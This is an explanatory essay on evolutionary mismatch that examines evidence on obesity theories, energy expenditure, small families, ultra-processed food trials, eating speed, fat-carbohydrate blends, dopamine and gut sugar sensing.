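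A complex, useful and widespread skill could easily be mistaken for an adaptation. Nearly all adults in many countries can read, for example. If every society had been literate for as long as anyone could remember, reading might look like an adaptation, but writing is only a few thousand years old.

Some evolutionary psychologists infer ancestral mechanisms from the problems people faced. For example, they reason that because predators killed our ancestors, selection must have produced a mechanism for avoiding them. In ProSocial World's *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (2020), Smith objects that avoiding predators could be one problem or a collection of smaller ones, such as noticing a snake and outrunning a cat. We therefore can't infer from the problem how many mechanisms there were or what each one did. Biologists who study other traits can use fossils, experiments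 and related species, but she thinks these methods are of little use for studying the human mind.

ProSocial World's *Is evolutionary psychology impossible?*, an evolutionary psychologist's reply to Smith, argues from one of her own examples. Smith accepts that the blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because all mammals have it, and birds too. If comparison with other species can solve the matching problem for blinking, the psychologist argues, it can also solve it for spatial memory or a mother's attachment to her young. The psychologist concedes that the field probably makes too little use of such comparisons.

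Comparison can't settle the matter for a trait that only humans have, such as language. According to the reply, scientists needn't observe every consequence of a hypothesis directly. They can ask which explanation best accounts for a trait's design, development and genetics, and requiring an ancestral counterpart gives them one more way to prove a hypothesis wrong.

This defeats the claim that evolutionary psychology is impossible, but it leaves many particular explanations without support. A mismatch explanation of sugary drinks starts from a liking for sweetness that people share with many other primates, while an explanation of how people choose leaders in large companies has much less comparative evidence to draw on. In *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*, Maung extends Smith's argument to mental disorders, including those that psychiatrists have attributed to mismatch.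 Moore, Witherington and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly, in *How Deep Do We Have to Go to Rehabilitate Evolutionary Psychology?*, that treating the mind as a set of evolved computing devices is incompatible with taking its development seriously.

### Varied environments and recent evolution

Another objection is that each trait has its own ancestral environment, so the savannah can't represent them all. The psychologist Steven Pinker answers this in *A defense of evolutionary psychology (mostly by Steve Pinker)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013). He argues that one only needs to know that police, literacy and plentiful high-calorie food are recent to claim that the brain isn't adapted to them, and that the savannah is shorthand for everything that came before. This is a good answer for sweets, because no earlier environment contained shops full of them, but it doesn't help the explanation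 of lawns, which depends on one particular landscape.

Human evolution also continued after people began to farm. The biologist Marlene Zuk's book *Paleofantasy* (2013) criticises the popular belief that modern people have Stone Age bodies. The standard counterexample is lactase persistence. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, but many people whose ancestors kept dairy animals retain it as adults.

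Simple arithmetic shows how fast such a change can happen. Suppose that carriers of a gene variant leave 5 per cent more surviving children than other people, and pass the variant to all of them. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 5 per cent each generation. The variant would spread from one person in a thousand to half the population in about 140 generations, or 3,500 years. With an advantage of 1 per cent, this would take about 17,000 years, which is longer than farming has existed.

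Strong selection could therefore have adapted some populations to milk. But industrial snack foods have been common for perhaps four generations, and in that time even the 5 per cent advantage would raise the variant's share only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Selection still acts on people. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) cites a study of American women that described slow and gradual selection for lower cholesterol and lower blood pressure. Recent evolution thus weakens claims that people are mismatched to farming more than it weakens claims that they are mismatched to changes of the last hundred years.

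### Explanations made after the fact

Anyone who knows that people overeat can imagine a past in which overeating was useful. *The Scientific Revolution of Evolutionary Psychology* (2024), a defence of the field, recommends judging the field by the size, universality and replicability of its findings rather than by how many papers it produces. Those are good standards for deciding whether a pattern is real, but a pattern that meets them can still fit several evolutionary explanations. A better way to test those explanations is to compare ones that make different predictions.

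Obesity allows such a comparison. Three well-known accounts agree that selection shaped how the body stores fat, but disagree about what it favoured.

### Famine, predators and insurance

The geneticist James Neel proposed the "thrifty genotype" in 1962 to explain why diabetes is common, and others later applied it to obesity. On this account, people who stored energy efficiently when food was plentiful were more likely to survive the next famine. Their descendants inherited this efficiency but no longer face famine.

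The biologist John Speakman objects that the thrifty gene hypothesis predicts more obesity than we see. If famine had favoured thrifty genes throughout human evolution, everyone should have them by now, and everyone with enough food should be fat. A variant with an advantage of just 1 per cent would spread from one person in a thousand to all but one in a thousand in about 35,000 years. Defenders can reply that serious famines became common only with farming. In the 12,000 years since, the same variant would have reached only about 11 per cent of people, so many people would still be lean.

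That reply still works only if people became fatter between famines. Yet McGrosky, Luke and colleagues (2025) note in *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* that obesity is rare in traditional farming and foraging communities today. Speakman also argues that famines kill mainly small children and old people, often through disease, so a little extra fat may have improved young adults' survival less than Neel's account requires.

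Speakman proposes instead that selection once kept an upper limit on body fat because predators caught fat animals more easily. After our ancestors had fire, weapons and large groups, predators killed too few of them to maintain the limit. Mutations that raised it were no longer harmful and spread or disappeared by chance, a process called genetic drift. Some people therefore inherited a high limit and others a low one. This explains why many people stay lean when food is plentiful, and it predicts that variants promoting fatness show little sign of past selection.

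If Speakman is right, a tendency to obesity is not an adaptation, but it could still be a mismatch. A similar case is that of island birds that lost their fear through neutral mutations before predators arrived, which Lloyd and colleagues count as a mismatch but Cofnas does not.

On the insurance hypothesis, which the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle and his colleagues developed for humans in 2017, the body adjusts its fat stores to the reliability of the food supply. Suppose that an animal without fat has a probability *q* of starving in a given year, and that *f* kilograms of fat reduce this to *q* × *e*^(−*f*/5). Each kilogram also adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of dying from something else, such as a predator. The total risk is

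*q* × *e*^(−*f*/5) + 0.002*f*,

which is lowest when *f* = 5 ln(100*q*). With these invented numbers, the best reserve is about 8 kg when *q* is 5 per cent and 15 kg when it is 20 per cent. Unlike the thrifty genotype, this account predicts that the same person will store more fat when meals become uncertain.

Researchers test this in people by studying food insecurity, which they measure with questionnaires about having too little food or poor food and worrying about future shortages. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* summarises a meta-analysis in which food-insecure people had 21 per cent higher odds of being overweight or obese than food-secure people. Among adult women in high-income countries, the odds were about 50 per cent higher. If 40 per cent of food-secure women were overweight or obese, for example, about 50 per cent of food-insecure women would be.

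The insurance hypothesis predicts the direction of this result but not its concentration in women, since men would also benefit from insurance. Poverty may explain part of the difference between countries, because people can't store extra energy if they can't get enough food. The pattern may not be universal. *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity*, a study in an upper-middle-income country, found a higher risk of obesity with severe food insecurity and no significant difference between the sexes.

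A simpler explanation is that people who are short of money buy cheap, energy-dense food. Surveys taken at one moment can't easily separate this from an evolved response to uncertainty. Carvajal-Aldaz, Cucalon and Ordonez (2022), in *Food insecurity as a risk factor for obesity*, conclude that studies have failed to explain the mechanism linking the two. Animal experiments support the evolved-response hypothesis more directly, but they don't show how much of human obesity it explains. The hypothesis doesn't explain weight gain in people with a secure food supply and no history of shortage.

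### Inactivity and energy expenditure

All three accounts leave open which recent change made obesity common. One popular candidate is inactivity, since desk workers might burn less energy than foragers and store the excess as fat. Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues (2012) tested this idea on the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, in *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity*. McGrosky, Pontzer and colleagues extended the comparison to 4,213 adults from 34 populations.

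The researchers measured energy use with doubly labelled water, which contains heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The body loses the hydrogen in water, but loses the oxygen in both water and carbon dioxide. The researchers used the difference between the two rates of loss to calculate how much carbon dioxide a person produces, and from that how much energy they use. To estimate the energy used in activity, they took 90 per cent of the total, which excludes the energy used in digestion, and subtracted the energy the body uses at rest. Someone who uses 10 megajoules a day, 6 of them at rest, uses about 3 on activity.

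People in richer populations used more total energy because they had larger bodies. After adjustment for body size and composition, age and sex, total expenditure was about 6 per cent lower in the most developed populations than in the least developed. Resting expenditure was 11 per cent lower, and energy spent on activity did not differ significantly. The Hadza's adjusted total expenditure matched that of the American and Norwegian groups.

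Men in the most developed economies had 12.5 percentage points more body fat than Hadza men. But a difference in adjusted energy expenditure equal to the largest gap between economic groups was associated with a difference of only about one percentage point in body fat. McGrosky and colleagues conclude that lower expenditure could explain at most about a tenth of the rise in body fat. *Doubly labelled water assessment of energy expenditure* supports this conclusion, reporting that activity-related expenditure did not fall during the decades when obesity increased.

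These results undermine any mismatch explanation in which desk work causes obesity mainly because it burns too little energy. They are compatible with the finding that foragers are far more active, because a large difference in activity need not produce an equal difference in total energy use. Inactivity could still contribute to obesity if it disrupts appetite, a possibility the researchers raise.

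The evidence for blaming food is less direct than the evidence against blaming inactivity. Most participants' weight was stable during measurement, so those who used more energy must have absorbed more, but the researchers didn't measure what they ate. The study also compared different people at one time, and the Hadza were its only foragers.

### Contraception and small families

Low fertility is harder to explain for anyone who thinks people still behave in ways that maximise fitness. Sexual desire is an evolved reward that used to lead to children, and contraception lets people obtain the reward without having children. Contraception doesn't exaggerate any natural cue, so it separates the proxy from the goal without a supernormal stimulus.

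Contraception makes small families easier to achieve, but it doesn't explain why people want them. A couple could raise six children before starting to use it. According to Liu and Lummaa (2013), evolutionary biologists became interested in the question in 1986, when Vining pointed out that high-status families in modern societies did not have more children despite their greater resources.

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposes that status is the proxy that no longer predicts fitness. For most of human history, wealth and status helped people's children survive and reproduce, so selection favoured people who pursued them and limited their family size accordingly. In rich countries almost every child survives anyway, while education and competition for good jobs have made raising a successful child much more expensive. Parents still pursue status for themselves and their children, but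 it no longer brings more descendants.

Others argue that small families eventually leave more descendants, because well-educated children with a large inheritance may have more children themselves. Suppose one couple has four children and another has two, and every later descendant of the first couple has two children. To catch up in three further generations, each descendant of the second couple would need to have 26 per cent more children than each descendant of the first. Over ten generations, 7 per cent more would be enough. A study that stops at the grandchildren could therefore miss a small but lasting advantage.

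Goodman and colleagues tested both views on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They had information on these people's parents and followed all their biological descendants to the end of 2009. Growing up in a small family clearly raised people's status. Compared with people from families of one or two children, those from families of seven or more had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower and family incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Some of the advantage reached the original parents' great-grandchildren, though it weakened over the generations. The advantage was largest in families that already had high status.

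The researchers found no matching gain in descendants. To estimate fitness, they multiplied the number of further children each living descendant was expected to have by the share of genes that descendant had inherited from the cohort member, and added the results. For instance, a grandchild expected to have 1.2 more children contributed 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3. The table shows differences, in standard deviations, between cohort members from larger families and those from families of one or two children, after adjustment for status and circumstances at birth.

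| Children in the family of origin | Own children | Grandchildren | Estimated fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 5–6 | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| 7 or more | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.12 |

The differences are all small, and those in the number of children could be due to chance. But if the adaptive view were right, the differences would run the other way and be large enough to make up for small families having fewer children. Cohort members who had more children also had more grandchildren and higher estimated fitness, with no sign of a decline even in the largest families. The average cohort member had 1.7 children, far fewer than the number that would have left the most descendants.

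The study is strong evidence against the idea that small families increase reproductive success within a few generations, at least in Sweden. It can't show what would have happened if the same couples had had more children, because couples who chose large families may have differed in health or temperament. Sweden's welfare state may also have protected large families from disadvantages they would face elsewhere. Large families sometimes had greater disadvantages in older societies. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* presents evidence from Finnish parish registers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries that women faced a trade-off between the number of their children and those children's success.

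Choosing to have a very small family in a rich country is therefore hard to call adaptive in terms of fitness. It may not be a failure in terms of welfare, though, since the children did better at school and earned more.

Childlessness is even harder to explain as a way of leaving more descendants. A childless person can help relatives, which Goodman and colleagues' measure doesn't count, but a parent shares half their genes with a child and, on average, only a quarter with a sibling's child. Someone who has no children instead of two would have to enable their siblings to raise four extra children to leave as many copies of their genes.

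## Energy-dense and ultra-processed food

If lower energy expenditure explains at most a tenth of the rise in body fat, as McGrosky and colleagues concluded, most of the rise probably comes from eating more. Food could lead people to overeat by exploiting any of three proxies. The first is taste, since sweetness used to indicate energy. The second is the reward that follows when the gut detects fat or carbohydrate, which may be especially strong if a food contains both. The third is satiation, the process that ends a meal. It relies on chewing and a full stomach as signs of how much energy a person has eaten, because most of the food is still undigested when they stop.

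If people overeat certain foods because of taste, they should like those foods better than the alternatives, whereas satiation signals that are too weak to stop them might lead them to overeat foods they like no better.

### The Nova classes

Recent trials mostly compare foods by how much manufacturers have processed them, using a system called Nova. Messina and Messina (2025), in *Nova fails to appreciate the value of plant‐based meat and dairy alternatives*, describe its four groups. Unprocessed and minimally processed foods include fruit, eggs, plain meat and milk. Culinary ingredients include oil, butter, sugar and salt. Processed foods, such as cheese and tinned vegetables, combine items from these two groups. Ultra-processed foods are industrial formulations that contain substances cooks rarely use, such as protein isolates, or additives that improve taste, colour or texture.

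The ultra-processed group includes soft drinks and sweets, but also infant formula and soya burgers. Bread can count as processed or ultra-processed, depending on its ingredients. Messina and Messina argue that the ultra-processed category is too broad to guide shoppers, and that studies have not linked many of its subcategories to poor health. Their affiliations include Soy Nutrition Institute Global, and Nova counts many soya products as ultra-processed. O’Neill, who supports policies to reduce ultra-processed food, also accepts in *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026) that such a mixed category invites misclassification, but defends it as practical for surveillance and policy.

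Nova is also limited as an explanation of overeating because people can't taste or feel which group a food belongs to. If they eat more ultra-processed food, they must be responding to some perceptible feature that tends to go with processing.

### Two weeks on a ward

Most later research starts from a 2019 trial by Kevin Hall of the US National Institutes of Health and his colleagues. Twenty adults lived on a hospital ward and ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two weeks, in random order. The researchers served about twice as much energy as each person needed, told participants to eat as much or as little as they liked, and weighed the leftovers. As served, the two diets had the same amounts of energy, fat, sugar, fibre and sodium.

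Participants ate 508 kcal more per day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet. According to the systematic review *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*, the extra energy came from carbohydrate (280 kcal) and fat (230 kcal), with no significant increase in protein.

This pattern fits an idea called protein leverage, in which people keep eating until they have had enough protein, and so eat more when their diet contains slightly less of it. If too little protein were the main cause of overeating, adding protein should stop it. O'Neill describes a German trial that compared two ultra-processed diets, each eaten for 54 hours, with 30 and 13 per cent of their energy from protein. People ate about 196 kcal a day less on the high-protein diet, but still more than they needed.

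Because Hall's team assigned the diets at random and measured everything people ate, the diets almost certainly caused the difference. A smaller Japanese trial with nine men found a larger difference, 814 kcal a day. But the diets in Hall's trial differed in so many ways that the result doesn't show which feature mattered.

### Eight weeks at home

The UPDATE trial tested whether processing still matters when people follow official dietary advice. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, recruited 55 London hospital staff with overweight or obesity, 50 of them women. Each was to spend eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight on an ultra-processed one, in random order, with a four-week break between. Both diets followed UK guidance. The researchers delivered about 4,000 kcal of food a day,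 and participants ate as much as they wanted.

People lost 2.06 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. Ultra-processed food therefore doesn't always cause weight gain, even when there is plenty of it. The participants already got about two thirds of their energy from ultra-processed food, so the ultra-processed diet mainly improved the nutritional quality of what they ate.

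The difference in energy intake between the two diets is less clear. Participants' food diaries suggested that they ate 327 kcal a day less on the minimally processed diet, while changes in their body composition implied a difference of about 170 kcal a day. The second figure is probably more reliable, because about a third of the participants analysed didn't return completed diaries for each diet, and people often misreport what they eat.

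Taste may have contributed to the result. Participants rated the flavours of the minimally processed diet lower, although their overall ratings of the meals didn't differ significantly. All ten people who dropped out during a diet were on the minimally processed one. But flavour wasn't the only difference, because the ultra-processed diet also contained more energy per gram and its foods came in their usual branded packaging.

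### The speed of eating

Hall's participants ate ultra-processed meals at 48 kcal a minute and unprocessed meals at 31. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) suspected that this difference in speed explained much of the overeating. To test this, *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* compared two diets that were both about 95 per cent ultra-processed. One used foods with textures that people eat quickly, and the other used foods that take longer to chew.

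Forty-one healthy Dutch adults ate each diet for two weeks. The researchers matched the meals for portion size and energy per gram, and did not tell participants how fast to eat. Participants liked the two diets equally, rating both about 70 out of 100.

Participants ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet. Of the 41, 37 ate at least 80 kcal a day less, and the effect didn't fade over the two weeks. They reported almost the same hunger and fullness on both diets. Their weight didn't differ significantly between the diets, although they lost 0.43 kg of fat on the slow one.

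People ate more at meals they liked better. But this effect was the same on both diets, and intake still differed by 365 kcal after correcting for it.

Eating speed differed by 43 per cent between the diets, and people ate about 15 per cent less food by weight on the slow diet. If they stopped eating after a fixed time, the amount they ate should have differed by about as much as their speed did, and if they stopped after a fixed weight of food, it shouldn't have differed at all. The result was in between, so both time and quantity probably contribute to satiation.

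A Singapore experiment that O'Neill reviews tested the effects of texture and processing separately. Fifty adults ate four lunches, which were soft and hard versions of ultra-processed and minimally processed meals. The soft ultra-processed lunch included instant mashed potato, and the soft minimally processed one included homemade mashed potato. People ate 21 to 26 per cent less when the food was hard, whether it was ultra-processed or minimally processed. They ate most at the soft ultra-processed lunch, about 300 kcal more than at the hard minimally processed one.

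Eating ultra-processed food might also do lasting damage to satiation. In *Satiety responsiveness following dietary exposure to ultra-processed foods*, van Bruinessen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in the participants of Forde's trial. They gave people the same 552 kcal meal before the trial and near the end of each diet, and took blood samples from 32 of them for three hours afterwards. The responses of four appetite-related gut hormones did not change. Participants reported slightly more hunger and less fullness in those hours after both diets, but the researchers suspect that two weeks of very large servings had made an ordinary portion seem small.

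A US trial in O'Neill's review supports the same conclusion. Twenty-seven young adults ate an ultra-processed diet and a diet with no ultra-processed food for two weeks each, in amounts set by the researchers. When they then ate freely from a buffet, their intake didn't differ overall after the two diets. Both trials were short, but they suggest that people overeat because of the food in front of them, not because earlier meals have impaired their ability to feel full.

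### Fat and carbohydrate together

Participants in Forde's trial liked the two diets equally, but wanting and liking can differ, so the diets may not have been equally rewarding. In 2018 DiFeliceantonio and colleagues measured reward by asking people to bid money for snacks. People bid more for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for snacks that contained mostly one or the other, although the snacks were equally liked, equally familiar and supplied the same energy. The effect was "supra-additive", as the combination raised bids by more than the separate effects of fat and carbohydrate added together.

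*Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight* (2021) replicated this finding in people of healthy weight, but in people with overweight or obesity, the balance of nutrients did not significantly affect bids. This is some evidence against the idea that an unusually strong response to the combination of fat and carbohydrate makes people fat, although becoming fat might weaken the response.

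Rats show a related effect. The ratio of fat to carbohydrate in snack food determined how much of it they ate when they were already full (Hoch, Kreitz and colleagues, 2015, *Fat/carbohydrate ratio but not energy density determines snack food intake*). Few natural foods contain large amounts of both, though milk does.

Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, asked whether the combination could explain Hall's results. Hall was one of the team. They calculated a "blend index" for each food and each meal. If *x* is carbohydrate's share of the energy from carbohydrate and fat together, then

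blend index = 1 − |2*x* − 1|.

A meal with 300 kcal of carbohydrate and 100 kcal of fat has an *x* of 0.75 and an index of 0.5. The index is 1 for a meal with 200 kcal of each and 0 for a meal with only carbohydrate or only fat. It doesn't include protein.

People can raise the index by combining foods. For example, 100 kcal of butter and 100 kcal of jam each have an index close to 0, but together they have an index close to 1. Hall's participants combined foods this way on both diets, so their meals had a higher index than the separate foods. Ultra-processed foods made this easier because many already contained both nutrients.

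| | Ultra-processed | Unprocessed |
|---|---|---|
| Foods eaten at lunch | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Whole lunches | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Foods eaten at dinner | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Whole dinners | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Breakfasts hardly differed between the diets. Meals with a more equal blend generally contained more energy. Meals that were mostly fat contained less energy than mixed ones, so fat's energy density alone can't explain the pattern. However, the blend may not have caused people to eat more, because someone who eats a larger meal probably tries more of the foods on the tray, which would tend to even out the blend.

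The two diets in Forde's trial also differed in blend index. The fast diet supplied 47 per cent of its energy as carbohydrate and 33 per cent as fat, for an index of about 0.83. The slow diet supplied 53 and 22 per cent, for an index of about 0.59. If more equal blends encourage eating, this difference would have added to the effect of texture. Forde and colleagues adjusted for the fat they served and still found a difference of 310 kcal a day, but fat and texture varied together in their trial, so a statistical adjustment can't fully separate them.

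### Larger meals with less energy

Brunstrom and colleagues also found that people ate 57 per cent more food by weight on the unprocessed diet, even though they took in less energy. All 20 participants ate more by weight. The average meal weighed 666 grams and contained 719 kcal, compared with 424 grams and 830 kcal on the ultra-processed diet. These figures leave out drinks and snacks, so the difference in energy is 330 kcal a day, compared with 508 when they are included.

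In earlier laboratory studies, people ate roughly the same weight of food when researchers changed its energy density, as if only a full stomach stopped them. Hall's participants instead ate a smaller weight of food on the ultra-processed diet. If they had eaten 666 grams of it at each meal, they would have taken in about 1,300 kcal. They took in 830, so eating less offset about four fifths of the extra energy. Satiation therefore worked fairly well on the ultra-processed diet, but not quite well enough to prevent weight gain.

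Foods with less than 1 kcal per gram, mainly fruit and vegetables, made up just over half the weight of the unprocessed meals. Participants ate these while leaving about 370 kcal of denser food, including pasta, steak and cream, so they were clearly not just choosing whatever had the most energy.

Brunstrom and colleagues infer that people seek micronutrients (vitamins and minerals). Foods with less than 1 kcal per gram supplied 42 per cent of the micronutrients that participants ate on the unprocessed diet, compared with 5 per cent on the ultra-processed diet. Carrots and spinach were the main sources of vitamin A in the unprocessed meals, while pancakes and French toast sticks were the richest sources in the ultra-processed meals. Someone seeking vitamin A would therefore fill up on vegetables on the unprocessed diet but take in a lot of energy on the ultra-processed diet. Brunstrom and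 colleagues call the reduction in energy intake "micronutrient deleveraging".

This explanation is post hoc, since they developed it from data Hall had collected for another purpose. They acknowledge that the data provide no direct evidence about mechanisms. Participants might have eaten fruit and vegetables because of habit, taste or a belief that they are healthy. They ate 99 per cent of the blueberries but only 25 per cent of the side salad, which fits a liking for sweetness at least as well as a search for vitamins. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to change the micronutrients in a food without changing its taste, and see whether people's choices gradually changed in response.

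Brunstrom and colleagues report that the blend index and the share of energy from fruit and vegetables together account for 88 per cent of the 330 kcal difference. This result is partly arithmetical, because the same 100 kcal of vegetables makes up 20 per cent of a 500 kcal meal but only 10 per cent of a 1,000 kcal meal. Larger meals would therefore tend to have a lower vegetable share even if vegetables had no effect on appetite.

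### Dopamine after a milkshake

Some researchers compare ultra-processed food to addictive drugs, arguing that it makes the brain release unusually large amounts of dopamine. Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, tested this in 50 adults whose weight ranged from healthy to severely obese. They used PET scans to measure how much of a radioactive tracer bound to dopamine receptors. Dopamine competes with the tracer for these receptors, so a rise in dopamine should reduce binding.

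The researchers scanned each person after an overnight fast, and again starting half an hour after the person began drinking a vanilla milkshake. It was high in fat and sugar and contained 418 kcal. On average, tracer binding in the striatum, a region involved in reward, did not change significantly. Responses varied a lot between people, but the variation was not reliably related to body fat.

The milkshake may still have released some dopamine. Stimulant drugs typically reduce tracer binding by 10 to 20 per cent and nicotine reduces it by about 5 per cent, but two scans of the same person can differ by about 6 per cent even without a drug. The milkshake's effect was probably much smaller than a stimulant's, but it could have been as large as that of nicotine, which is addictive. Darcey and colleagues also excluded people with a history of addiction or disordered eating, who might respond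 more strongly.

Darcey and colleagues' result conflicts with a pilot study by Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, which reported a dopamine response. Darcey and colleagues suspect that positive results from much smaller studies than theirs were due to chance. *The battle over “food addiction”* argues that fat and sugar together stimulate addictive overeating more effectively than fat alone, citing evidence that people eat less on high-fat, low-carbohydrate diets. But that evidence doesn't show that the combination acts on dopamine as a drug does.

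The second scan began after people had finished drinking, so it measured the effects of digestion and could have missed a brief response to taste. Another team scanned ten adults while they sipped milkshakes and reported a quick response to the taste and a later one from the gut.

### Is any of this food supernormal?

O'Neill describes many ultra-processed foods as "supernormal combinations" of fat, refined carbohydrate and salt. Researchers classify a food as hyper-palatable if, for example, fat and simple sugars each provide more than 20 per cent of its energy, or if fat provides more than 25 per cent and sodium makes up at least 0.3 per cent of its weight. These thresholds are based on a food's contents, not on how much people prefer it. Well-salted chips fried at home could meet the second set without being ultra-processed.

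The four questions give a different answer for each of the three proxies.

| Question | Taste | Fat with carbohydrate | Satiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which natural cue? | sweetness, saltiness | the gut's detection of both nutrients | chewing, time, fullness |
| Is it exaggerated? | often | yes, compared with most natural foods | no, it is weaker |
| Is the exaggerated version preferred? | no direct test in these trials | yes, in bids by people of healthy weight | does not apply |
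| Does responding carry a cost? | probably, but of unknown size | perhaps larger meals | 369 kcal a day in Forde's trial |

The combination of fat and carbohydrate is the strongest candidate for a supernormal stimulus, because people paid more for it in a fair comparison. The feeding trials can't establish such a preference, because they gave people one diet at a time and measured only how much they ate.

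Soft food that people eat quickly provides weaker versions of the cues that normally end a meal, which makes it almost the opposite of a supernormal stimulus. A person eating it is more like a gull that keeps sitting on a wooden egg because it never hatches than one that prefers the biggest egg. This could still be an evolutionary mismatch if satiation evolved with food that needed more chewing, but it doesn't require an exaggerated reward.

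Forde's trial is therefore a serious problem for the view that people overeat mainly because food tastes irresistible. The fast diet could have been more reinforcing without being better liked, since it contained more fat and sugar. If so, the difference between the diets might have grown as participants learned which meals were most rewarding. It didn't, but most of the foods were familiar products, so participants may have learned this years earlier.

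Reward and satiation may also matter at different times. In every trial, people received free food and could not choose which kind they ate, so satiation strongly influenced the result. In a shop, people choose before they eat, and taste and learned rewards may matter more. Price also matters. O'Neill cites an estimate that a week of ultra-processed meals at 2,000 kcal a day costs about $106, compared with $151 for minimally processed ones. Some people may buy ultra-processed food simply because it is cheaper.

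The best evidence from everyday life is about how much people eat. In *Within-Person Variation in Ultra-Processed Food Consumption*, Gombi Vaca, Martinez-Steele and colleagues (2026) used a national survey in which 38,854 Brazilians reported what they had eaten on two separate days. They compared each person's two days to avoid mistaking stable differences between people for effects of food. When ultra-processed food's share of energy was 10 percentage points higher, people ate 39 kcal more that day, with about 192 kcal more from ultra-processed food and 153 kcal less from everything else.

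If this relationship held over the whole range, going from no ultra-processed food to 80 per cent would add about 310 kcal a day, which is less than in Hall's trial but still substantial. However, the participants reported what they ate from memory, and the survey can't show what caused the increase. A birthday party, for example, might lead someone to eat more food overall and more cake.

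## Sweeteners and sweet taste without calories

The feeding trials changed texture, nutrients and flavour together, so it is hard to tell what led people to overeat. Calorie-free sweeteners allow a cleaner test, because a diet drink can taste much like a sugary one while supplying almost no energy. An animal guided by sweetness alone would respond to both drinks in the same way.

Taste cells on the tongue detect sweetness with a receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. Sugars activate it, and so do some substances that supply no energy, often in far smaller amounts. *Potential Effects of Low-Calorie Sweeteners on Human Health* (Chen, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports that sucralose is 600 times as sweet as table sugar. About 50 milligrams could therefore replace 30 grams of sugar in a drink and remove about 120 kcal.

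Mice that lack either protein show no preference for sweeteners such as saccharin and sucralose. However, *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs* reports that these mice still prefer sugar, especially at high concentrations and in tests lasting a day or two. They prefer it less strongly than normal mice do, but taste alone can't explain the preference that remains.

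### A second sensor in the gut

De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, studied mice that lacked a protein needed to transmit sweet taste signals. According to Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste*, these mice came to prefer sugar water to plain water within about ten minutes. They never developed a preference for sucralose, which normal mice liked. Sugar also raised dopamine in their ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward, even though they could not taste its sweetness.

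De Araujo and colleagues concluded that the mice were responding to calories. Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, reached a different conclusion. They gave normal mice a choice between solutions of glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations that were about equally attractive. The mice drank both at a similar rate at first, but within 48 hours they drank almost only the glucose. Mice without sweet receptors made the same switch.

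Tan and colleagues then tried other substances, and the results did not follow the energy content.

| Substance | Supplies energy | Activates the glucose-sensing nerve cells | Mice learn to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | yes | yes | yes |
| Fructose | yes | hardly | no |
| MDG, a glucose-like molecule the body can't use | no | yes | yes |

The substances that worked all enter cells through a transporter called SGLT1, which carries glucose out of the intestine. Blocking it greatly reduced the nerve response to glucose. Table sugar splits into glucose and fructose during digestion, so de Araujo's mice may have been responding to the glucose rather than to the calories.

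The signal travels along the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem. When Tan and colleagues silenced the brainstem neurons that respond to sugar, the mice still chose sweet drinks over water, but they no longer learned to prefer sugar to sweetener. The researchers also produced the signal without sugar. They offered mice two flavours, one sweeter than the other, and put a drug that switched on these neurons in the less sweet one. The share the mice drank of that flavour rose from 18 to 61 per cent. It stayed at about 20 per cent in ordinary mice, whose neurons the drug did not switch on.

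Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, traced mice's preference for sugar over sucralose to neuropod cells, which sit in the lining of the intestine and connect directly to the vagus nerve. These cells respond to both sugar and sucralose but release a different chemical messenger for each. The researchers threaded an optical fibre into the intestines of mice whose neuropod cells they could silence with green light. Given an hour to choose between sugar and sucralose with the light on, these mice took 59 per cent of their drink as sugar, compared with 91 per cent for littermates whose cells did not respond to the light. The preference returned when the light was off.

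The route to the brain is less certain than these experiments suggest. *Learning of food preferences* cites several studies in which animals learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose even after surgeons had cut the branches of the vagus nerve below the diaphragm. Evidence about people is also limited. Buchanan and colleagues grew intestinal tissue from one human donor, and it released the sugar messenger in response to sugar but not sucralose. Charles Zuker, who led Tan's group, believes people have essentially the same pathway, according to HHMI, the research institute that supports his work.

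### The check can fail too

The gut sensor makes sweetness harder to exploit. A mouse given a sweet liquid without sugar drinks some but soon learns to prefer one with sugar, whereas a gull sitting on a wooden egg isn't corrected as quickly.

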